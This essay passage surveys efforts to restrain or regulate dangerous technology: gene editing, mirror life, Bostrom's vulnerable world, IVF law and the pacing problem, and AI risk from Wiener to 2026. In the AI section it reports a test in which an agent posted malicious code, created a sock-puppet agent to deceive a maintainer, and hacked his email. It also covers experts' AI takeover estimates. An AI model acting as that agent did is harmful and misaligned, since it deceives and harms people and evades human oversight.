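CRISPR, a gene-editing method dating from 2012, made it much cheaper and easier to change DNA at a chosen point. In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another of the Asilomar organisers, joined other biologists in calling for a moratorium on changes that people would pass on to their children. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to make such changes until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies said that trials might one day be acceptable, but only for serious diseases, when there were no reasonable alternatives, and under strict oversight.

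In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV and their mother did not, and clinics could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. The procedure therefore exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so nobody knew whether they would work. A third edited child was born the next year.

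Chinese guidelines had forbidden the use of genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy since 2003, nine years before CRISPR, but they carried no criminal penalty. In the United States, Congress had barred the drug regulator from considering such trials, and many European countries had banned them outright. He Jiankui worked with money he had raised himself and a forged ethical approval. Several American scientists knew what he was planning, and some tried to talk him out of it, but none made his plan public.

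In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, and the World Health Organization published recommendations for governing the technique that year. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a similar plan in 2019, but the Russian health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody else reported a birth from an edited embryo.

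The rule He Jiankui broke was older than the technology he used, so the law had not lagged behind invention in this case. But the rule carried no serious penalty, and nobody was responsible for detecting violations. As for the moral gap, many laboratories had the skill to do what He did, and almost all of them refrained. That would have been called a success in 1974, but three children have to live with the results of He's embryo editing.

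### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, and their proteins are made from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one (the number is from CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*).

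*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that immune systems work largely by recognising the shapes of molecules, and that they have never encountered the shapes of mirror-image molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and crops without much resistance, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. Some of the scientists who signed had once hoped to build mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards doing so.

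The danger is still hypothetical. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mirror life is ten to thirty years away, and Ireland knows of no group now trying to create it. But governments in the United States, Europe and China have funded work toward it, some as recently as 2019. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and that further progress could enable a wider range of people to attempt it.

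So far, the view that nobody should build a mirror organism is shared mostly among scientists, including nearly all who have spoken publicly on the subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, but no treaty specifically forbids building one. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that in June 2026 scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. It is hard to decide how much earlier research a ban should cover. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. Banning all work on them could deprive patients of those drugs, but a ban on only the last step might come too late.

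The risks of mirror life are also harder to test safely. The 1974 moratorium was easy to end because researchers could test weakened *E. coli* on mice and learn that they had been too cautious, but the most direct test of whether a mirror bacterium is dangerous would be to make one.

### Bostrom's urn

Each of these efforts relied on persuading nearly everyone capable of the dangerous work to refrain from it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what happens when almost anyone can do such work. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back in the urn.

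His main example imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a state can easily obtain. Scientists might have kept the simpler method secret for a while, but students would soon have worked it out. Governments could not have collected all the glass. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, a few would have done it out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

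Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most unpopular crimes, there is no dependable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

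Voluntary restraint gets harder as a capability spreads. Suppose each group able to do something dangerous has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going ahead despite a moratorium, and the groups decide independently.

| Groups with the capability | Chance that all of them refrain |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The groups in the last row are no less responsible than those in the first, but there are more of them. Bostrom uses similar reasoning against Persson and Savulescu's hope of relying on better morals. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take for a given black ball to cause disaster. If the answer could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, then halving the number of such people covers only about 0.3 of those six factors of ten, which lowers the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points.

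Bostrom thinks it is pointless to try to stop technology in general, but sensible to delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. He would presumably support the mirror life warning. Once a black ball is cheap and widespread, he thinks the only general protection is policing that can stop people before they act. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by software that alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour.

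Critics often take this as a recommendation. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about the hypothesis, replies that the claim is conditional, and Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. He also acknowledges the main objection, that total surveillance would help a despot crush any rebellion and that a world government in bad hands might never let anyone replace it. But he argues that nobody could build such a system in the days or hours after a black ball appeared. A government would therefore have to build it in advance, on the suspicion that one might appear, and the danger of tyranny would begin at once. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for remedies that do more harm than good.

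The system would also have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom supposes that after losing a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the software and officers could still wrongly lock up no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may create the people Bostrom fears. His example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to conquer the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and surveillance that produced more plotters would partly defeat its purpose. Ćirković would rather map in advance which technologies lead to which. The mirror life warning is a good example of such mapping. The approach has limits, since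 no map drawn in 1930 would have included the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer.

### When restraint held

In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most of the American ones depended on the same funder. The requested pause was narrow and temporary. Berg thought it also mattered that the participants wanted the research to continue and preferred writing the rules themselves to having others write them. He doubted that the same method would work for embryo research, where people disagree about values and some oppose the work on any terms.

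The embryo editing consensus had few of these advantages. By 2018 a small team with private money and the help of a fertility clinic could break it, and the first to do so could expect to be famous. The consensus had no date or experiment that would end it. It held much better after China imprisoned He Jiankui, although the outrage and his ruined career may have deterred others as much as the prison sentence did.

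Voluntary restraint can fail even when only a few laboratories can do the work. Fewer groups could study chain reactions in 1939 than could splice genes in 1974, but the physicists' first attempt at secrecy failed because one group did not want to give up credit for publishing first. Cohen and Boyer faced a similar temptation in 1974, but the pause would delay their work by only months, and everyone else had agreed to stop at the same time.

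A narrow agenda also helps, which is uncomfortable for Asilomar's critics. More than 300 people met at the same place in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes a much wider mix of participants and a programme that included biological weapons. The wider scope made the meeting fairer but less able to produce a rule. Matthew Cobb, who attended, wrote in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books) that with so many interests and no dominant issue, there could never be a single focused discussion like the one in 1975.

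Several conditions that helped the 1974 pause also apply to mirror life. Few laboratories could seriously attempt it, public funders can refuse to pay for it, and the scientists closest to the work have warned of the danger. But nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so scientists who promise not to are giving up very little. Their agreement will be harder to maintain if the work becomes cheap enough for a team like He Jiankui's.

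## In vitro fertilisation and the claim that law trails technology

Molecular biologists wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA themselves, but with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), some legislatures wrote detailed rules and others hardly any. In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman, fertilise them in a dish and, a few days later, place one or more of the embryos in a womb. The first IVF births in Britain and the United States came less than four years apart, so if law lags because technology moves too fast, it should have lagged by about the same amount in both countries.

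### Fears before the first birth

In 1923 Haldane forecast that the first child grown outside the womb would arrive in 1951. He was predicting something much more ambitious than IVF, in which the embryo spends only a few days outside the body. Nobody has yet grown a child outside the womb from fertilisation to birth.

By 1969 the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues had fertilised human eggs in a laboratory, and the objections became more specific. Leon Kass, an American physician and biochemist, asked in the title of a 1971 article whether IVF babies would be "unethical experiments on the unborn". The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Understanding Legal Responses to Technological Change of In Vitro Fertilization* (2005), explains that critics such as Kass thought there was too little evidence about possible harm to the child. Their objection was hard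 to answer because doctors could learn whether IVF was safe for children only by using it to conceive them, and those children could not consent to the risk. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, partly because its advisers wanted tests on primates first, and the two men continued with private money.

Kass had another objection, which would apply even if IVF proved safe. He wrote in 1972 that "the laboratory production of human beings is no longer human procreation". Others raised similar objections when Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978. The British MP Leo Abse asked how far people were going to "play God", and a spokesman for the Catholic archdiocese of New York compared IVF to "switching the marital bed into a chemistry set".

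The fears about children's health were reasonable, but most did not come true. By 2005, studies that excluded twins and triplets had found only minor differences in birth weight and length of pregnancy, though possible links with a few conditions needed more research. More than three million IVF children had been born by 2010 (Lyerly, 2010, *Marking the Fine Line*), and more recent estimates exceed ten million.

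Polls give some support to Haldane's view that disgust at a biological invention fades. Approval of IVF rose from 60 per cent of Americans in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1994, and from 77 per cent of Australians in 1981 to 85 per cent in 2000. But a majority in both countries accepted it from the start.

### The Warnock committee and the fourteen-day limit

In July 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and research on embryos. The committee reported two years later that IVF was an established treatment and that a public authority should license it. Embryo research was more contentious, because it meant destroying them.

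The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) recounts that the committee asked how it was right to treat an embryo, rather than trying to decide when human life or personhood begins. It concluded that the law should give embryos some but not absolute protection, so research could go ahead up to a limit. The committee chose fourteen days for two main reasons. An embryo at that age cannot feel pain, and it is about to form the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks out the axis of the body. Before the streak forms, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is not yet a definite single individual.

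The committee wanted a limit partly for its own sake. It did not think that an embryo suddenly gains moral status on the fifteenth day. Warnock wrote that people wanted "some principles or other" to govern the new techniques, and the report referred to a proper fear of "a rudderless voyage into unknown and threatening seas".

Parliament took another six years to act. Meanwhile, from 1985, the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional college ran a voluntary licensing scheme. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 then put the fourteen-day limit into law and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Its members had to include doctors and researchers, but they could not control it. Parliament put a few outright bans in the Act and left the detail to ministers' regulations and the HFEA's code of practice, which could change without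 a new Act.

At the time, laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only five or six days. Scientists reached the limit in 2016, 26 years after it became law, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for about two weeks and then destroyed them. No American federal law required the New York team to stop, but the team followed the limit.

Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit deserves much credit. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), she points out that it banned something nobody could do, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they could do it. She suggests it may have been only a symbol of what the public would accept. She is right about the first 26 years, but since 2016 the limit has required researchers to destroy embryos they might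 have kept growing. A ban is also easier to pass before the work it would stop has begun, which is a good reason to pass it early.

On 8 December 2026, after an 18-month review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended raising the limit to 30 days. This would let scientists study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. They know little about the third and fourth weeks of development because donated tissue from miscarriages and abortions is available only from about day 28. Researchers would need to justify to the HFEA a specific time limit for each project beyond fourteen days. The council also considered 56 days but found less public support for it. The Health Council of the Netherlands had already recommended 28 days, according to *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows.

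The Christian Institute (2026), a campaign group, called the British proposal "a moral outrage". The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut objected that useful discoveries do not by themselves justify giving up an ethical limit. Xu Yue (2026) reports in China Science Daily that Hurlbut gave the example of destroying groups of neurons in a living person's brain, which researchers may not do even if the person consents and the knowledge would be valuable. The comparison will persuade those who think an embryo's claim to protection is close to a person's, but the Warnock committee had given embryos a weaker claim.

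Parliament has not decided. If it extends the limit to 30 days, and scientists ask for another extension as soon as they can grow embryos that long, Smajdor's description of the limit will look more accurate.

### The United States

American officials considered IVF earlier than British ones. In May 1979 a federal Ethics Advisory Board concluded that IVF research was acceptable under certain conditions, including a fourteen-day limit. The board thought an embryo deserved "profound respect", though not necessarily the full rights of a person. Warnock's committee reached a similar view five years later.

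The government then stopped funding the board. Federal rules required the board's approval for any federally funded IVF research, so no such research could be funded until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. Two years later, Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year. Neither the approval requirement nor the ban controlled private clinics, which did not need federal money.

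| | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First IVF birth | 1978 | 1981 |
| National ethics report | 1984 | 1979 |
| National licensing of clinics and embryo research | 1990 | None |
| Main national law on IVF | Act of 1990 | Act of 1992 on reporting success rates |

The 1992 Act required clinics to publish their success rates, but the government provided no money to run the scheme until 1996. In the report for 2002, 37 of 428 clinics had failed to comply. The Act also told officials to write a model programme for certifying laboratories, but no state had adopted it by 2005.

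American clinics had some rules to follow. Federal agencies regulated some laboratory tests and the screening of donors, and some states went much further. Louisiana, for example, gave an embryo outside the body the legal status of a person. Over 95 per cent of clinics belonged to a professional society whose members had to follow its guidelines or face expulsion, though by 2001 the society had never expelled anyone for breaking them.

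Bennett Moses lists several proposed reasons why Congress did so little, including constitutional limits, deference to doctors, a preference for free markets, and fear of getting involved in the abortion dispute. None of these concerns the speed of the technology.

### The pacing problem

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others call the mismatch between technology and law the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, Marchant argued that technology is accelerating, that legislators wrote many existing laws as if technology would stay much the same, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to adjust. He has also argued that existing agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and money to regulate new technologies comprehensively. The pacing problem is a version of the institutional gap and resembles Ogburn's cultural lag.

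Lawyers have made similar complaints for decades. In 1970 an Australian judge described law as marching with medicine "but in the rear and limping a little". In 1987 another judge, Michael Kirby, compared science to a hare and law to a tortoise.

Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, complained that people who say law cannot "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean. Killing someone with a newly invented device is murder, just as it is with bare hands. She noted that most new products, such as the electric can opener, raise no legal difficulty. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), she distinguished four problems that people describe as law falling behind.

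A new activity may need its own rules, as IVF did before 1990 and American railways did a century earlier. In 1890 only 16,287 of the country's 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes, although the brakes could prevent many deaths among railway workers. Congress required safety equipment in 1893.

In other cases, rules exist but it is unclear how they apply. When Mary Sue and Junior Davis divorced in Tennessee, they disagreed about what to do with their frozen embryos. In 1989 the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to Mary Sue. An appeal court then gave the couple joint control. In 1992 the state's supreme court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property and weighed the couple's interests against each other.

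A clear rule may also cover too much or too little. In 1984 Virginia banned the sale of body parts, with exceptions for hair, blood and other self-replicating fluids. The ban also covered human eggs, which doctors had only just begun to transfer from one woman to another, until the legislature exempted them in 1991. Many laws on sperm donation were too narrow, because they required disease tests that would have made equal sense for egg donors but mentioned only sperm.

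Finally, a rule can lose its justification. Under a Californian law of 1872, a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was conclusively presumed to be the father of her child. This was a sensible way to avoid speculation when nobody could test paternity, but made much less sense once blood tests could rule a man out. California changed the law in 1980 to allow such tests.

The four problems need different remedies. A court can settle an uncertainty such as the one in Tennessee, but it cannot set up a system of licences and inspections. Waiting may be sensible when judges can adapt an old rule case by case, but it may be harmful when people need protection from something no rule covers. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) adds that most old laws apply to new technology without confusion, so talk of a race between law and technology exaggerates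 the problem.

The scope of British law has also been unclear. The 1990 Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning makes an embryo without fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos.

Embryo models, structures grown from stem cells that imitate parts of early development, present a newer difficulty. They fall outside the British rules, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics warned in June 2026 that science was outpacing the Act. Australian officials interpret their country's law as treating the models like embryos, which has effectively halted the research there. Arguably, the British law covers too little and the Australian law too much, so passing a law sooner would not necessarily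 have helped. British researchers have a voluntary code for the models, published in 2024, and no one has shown that the lack of a statute has yet caused harm.

### Did slow law do any harm?

Multiple births are probably the best evidence that the lack of a rule harmed people. Doctors often transferred several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy, but twins and triplets are more likely to be born early and to have health problems. From the early 1990s the British regulator allowed at most three embryos per treatment, and it later lowered the limit to two for most women. American doctors had only professional guidelines. In 2002 about 35 per cent of American births after IVF were multiple, compared with around a quarter in Britain.

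In 2009 a Californian woman gave birth to eight babies after her doctor had transferred twelve embryos. A British clinic could have lost its licence for transferring that many. The state medical board used its ordinary powers to revoke the doctor's licence in 2011, which may have deterred others but came too late to prevent the births.

*In Vitro Fertilization and the Law* argues that American legal neglect "compromised a medical breakthrough" and cites an increased risk of birth defects. Bennett Moses describes research that attributed much of that risk to multiple births and characteristics of the mothers. If that is right, a limit on the number of embryos transferred would have been one of the most useful rules Congress could have made.

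The case for such a rule is slightly weaker than it looks. Most American patients paid for IVF themselves, so they had more reason to risk transferring several embryos at once. The share of multiple births also fell below 10 per cent in both countries by the early 2020s, as doctors got better at choosing and freezing embryos and American professional guidelines became stricter. A federal limit would probably have prevented harm in the 1990s and 2000s, but the United States eventually got a similar result without one.

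The speed of the technology does not explain why Congress set no limit. Congress had more than a decade, starting in 1991, to copy a British rule. The Australian state of Victoria legislated on IVF in 1984, four years after its first IVF birth. The British Act came twelve years after Louise Brown's birth, but professional guidelines and then voluntary licensing covered part of that time.

Sheila Jasanoff, who criticised the Asilomar meeting for its narrow agenda, also objects to the claim that law lags behind technology. In her view, it implies that scientists act and everyone else can only react, which gives governments an excuse for not acting earlier. She thinks law and technology shape each other from the beginning. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she compared how Britain, Germany and the United States dealt with biotechnology, and attributed the differences to their political cultures.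 The history of IVF supports her. The American government had a serious report within a year of the first birth but chose to stop funding the board that wrote it, so "the law could not keep up" is a poor description of what happened.

Her objection is weaker for the Davis embryos. Tennessee's legislators could have settled the matter in advance, but nobody can draft rules for every possible use of a technique. The judges who disagreed did so in good faith, and some legal delay occurs because hard cases take time to settle.

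### The defence of general law

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the American law professor Gregory Dickinson makes nearly the opposite complaint to Marchant's, that legislators usually act too much and too soon. In his account, from the printing press to artificial intelligence, people have marvelled at new technologies, then feared them, then passed laws against them. He says legislators know too little about where a technology is going to write good detailed rules, large companies influence the drafting, and agencies find the rules hard to revise. For example, after Mississippi required social media companies to check users' ages in 2024, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

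Dickinson would rely mainly on the old general law of contract, injury, property and crime, and let judges extend it case by case. "Fraud is still fraud", he writes. "Harm is still harm." He accepts that new legislation is sometimes necessary but thinks it should be rare, modest and general.

IVF provides some support for the view that existing law can deal with new technology. In 1973 a senior doctor at a New York hospital deliberately ruined a colleague's attempt to fertilise an egg for Doris Del Zio and her husband. No legislature had passed a law on IVF, but in August 1978 a jury awarded her $50,000 under the ordinary law of emotional distress.

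A scandal at a Californian clinic in 1995 gives more mixed evidence. Doctors there had taken patients' eggs and embryos and given them to other women without permission. The patients sued under existing law, and the University of California paid more than $20 million in settlements. But it was unclear whether taking an embryo counted as theft, because theft laws protect property. Prosecutors instead won a conviction against one of the doctors for fraudulent billing, and in 1996 California made it a specific crime to use eggs, sperm or embryos without consent.

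Old general laws can also have unexpected effects. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that an 1872 statute on the wrongful death of children applied to frozen embryos. Several clinics stopped IVF treatment for fear of being sued, and the legislature gave them immunity less than three weeks later. The immunity law fits Dickinson's recommendation that new laws be rare and modest, but the uncertainty came from the kind of durable law he wants people to rely on.

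The British experience is harder for him to explain, because Parliament wrote a detailed law for one technology and created a specialist agency, yet Britain remained a leader in the field. The stem cell biologist Robin Lovell-Badge wants the fourteen-day limit raised, but according to Xu he still called the Act extremely valuable for responsible research.

The ordinary law of fraud, contract and injury works best when an injured person can sue, as Doris Del Zio and the Californian patients could. It would not have limited how long the Cambridge scientists could grow an embryo, because nobody would have had grounds to sue them for continuing.

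## Artificial intelligence from 1960 to 2026

In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a computer might finish its task before anyone had worked out what it was doing. Courts and regulators, by contrast, can usually deal with a medical technique about as fast as doctors use it.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, points out that Wiener was warning about intelligent machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1950 he feared that a small group would use machines, "helpless by themselves", to control everyone else, a fear close to the power explanation. In 1960 he was more worried about machines that did exactly what their owners had asked.

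Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took his main example from draughts. An IBM program adjusted its own play by analysing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of practice it could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But they may understand it only after it has acted, when criticism is useless, just as a driver who reacts correctly to a wall will still hit it if the car is going too fast.

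An off switch solves this problem only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are, even though his muscles work.

The danger also depends on people giving the machine a purpose that differs from the one they have in mind. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought a machine might similarly win a war on points at the cost of national survival. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. The rules of those games could be wrong. When people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is what they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

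This is a foresight gap caused by a lack of time. It applies only to machines that act too fast for their supervisors to keep up, which rules out one of Wiener's examples. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example doesn't fit because the owner had six months to check his inventory.

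Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is "not a genie", has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, produces nothing that people have not put into it. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He remained critical of Wiener, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later set of comments on Wiener's papers, he referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

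Most of Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's argument, which requires only a careless instruction and a fast machine, and so applies even to a bottle factory with no will of its own. Samuel is right that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in, if "put in" includes everything that follows from the instructions. But people may not foresee what follows, just as mathematicians can take a century to prove a theorem that follows from their axioms.

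The part about rules is now the most outdated. A modern language model learns from enormous amounts of text, not from rules written by programmers. Developers then adjust it with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude was trying to complete a challenge and posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email.

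The incident is much closer to what Wiener feared than to what Samuel described, because nobody had given the agent a rule for inventing accomplices. Samuel could still say that the goal came from the people who set the challenge.

### How often people make the claim

Samuel and Wiener wrote only a few pages each, but the present dispute fills thousands of hours of recorded talk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to sort through some of it in *Why They Disagree*, released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They studied episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and others.

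Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third compared their outputs and produced the final version. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value, and added premises the guests had left unstated. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

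The models then grouped chains that relied on the same mechanism. These are the most common pessimistic arguments about human extinction, with one from the debate about jobs:

| Argument, as the study labels it | Chains | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| Runaway technology outpaces human control | 11 | 10 |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 |
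| Rapid AI progress outpaces safety and foresight | 9 | 9 |
| Disruption outpaces institutional adaptation (jobs) | 5 | 5 |

The two arguments about extinction that contain the word "outpaces" account for 20 of the 115 pessimistic chains on that subject, or about 17 per cent. The "runaway technology" argument is the general form of the outpacing claim, and covers biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. Its premise is that capability grows faster than "human wisdom, oversight, and foresight", which treats the moral, institutional and foresight gaps as one, as Churchill did in 1931. The most common argument is instead that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous, however slowly people had built it.

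The study also examined where optimists and pessimists disagree. On extinction, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements concerned causes and 26 per cent forecasts, while only 19 per cent concerned current facts and 11 per cent values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. The first disagreement is about the outpacing claim itself, so it matters more to the debate than its share of the chains suggests.

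One host chose all the guests, and the number who make an argument is not evidence that it is right. The recordings also predate the mathematical results of mid-2026, which may have changed some of the forecasts.

### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

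No major laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it had already planned not to be. He thought the letter lacked technical detail.

The letter did get attention. In May, several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the UN secretary-general cited the statement within two weeks as a reason for global action. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the letter.

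The biologists in 1974 paused their own experiments, but most of the people who signed the 2023 letter did not run the laboratories that would have had to stop. The letter also called for experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but nobody knew how to show that a system met that standard.

In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement about extinction, and they went on building AI. Ignorance of the danger therefore can't explain the failure. Each could say that a rival would carry on if they stopped. That may have been a sincere reason, but each also stood to gain by continuing.

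### Christiano and Hinton in November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF, ran AI safety at the American government's testing institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. Wells (2026) records in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one citizen against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible.

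A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk for the coming year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher than 10 per cent if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. A 50 per cent risk over three years works out at about 21 per cent a year if the risk is constant (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), so the figures are consistent. But they are one expert's judgement. No AI takeover has ever happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

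Christiano thinks that, without a slowdown, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that AI much better than people at almost everything will exist within a year. He told Patel that companies' methods of assessing risk were probably not mature enough to notice problems and respond in time, which is Wiener's argument applied to an organisation. He also fears that if a company did slow down, a less careful rival could steal its system.

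Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Fixing this would take perhaps six to twelve months. He admitted that few people share his view, and stressed that he was not speaking for the board.

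Like the biologists' pause of 1974, this pause would be narrow and would end once a specific task was finished. Better security would only make it safer to slow down later; it would not align a system's goals with those of its makers.

Hinton explained at the lectures why he thinks control is difficult. He said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". He compared a person supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said that there are few examples in nature of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. Wiener made the same point in 1960 when he wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master.

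The comparison proves less than it seems to, because shareholders, unlike a five-year-old, have auditors, contracts and courts to help them control managers who know far more about the business than they do. But auditors are about as clever as the managers they check, and people might have no equally clever auditor for an AI.

### The Vatican's version

The Vatican has argued for more than a decade that moral development lags behind technology. The argument at first concerned technology in general. In *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical mainly about the environment, Pope Francis wrote that technology had grown immensely without "a development in human responsibility, values and conscience". He was following the theologian Romano Guardini, who had argued after the Second World War that modern people had never learned to use power well.

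Francis blamed power as well as character. He wrote that nuclear energy, biotechnology and computing had given great dominance to those with the knowledge and money to use them. He rejected technological determinism because he thought people were free to limit technology and direct it towards something better.

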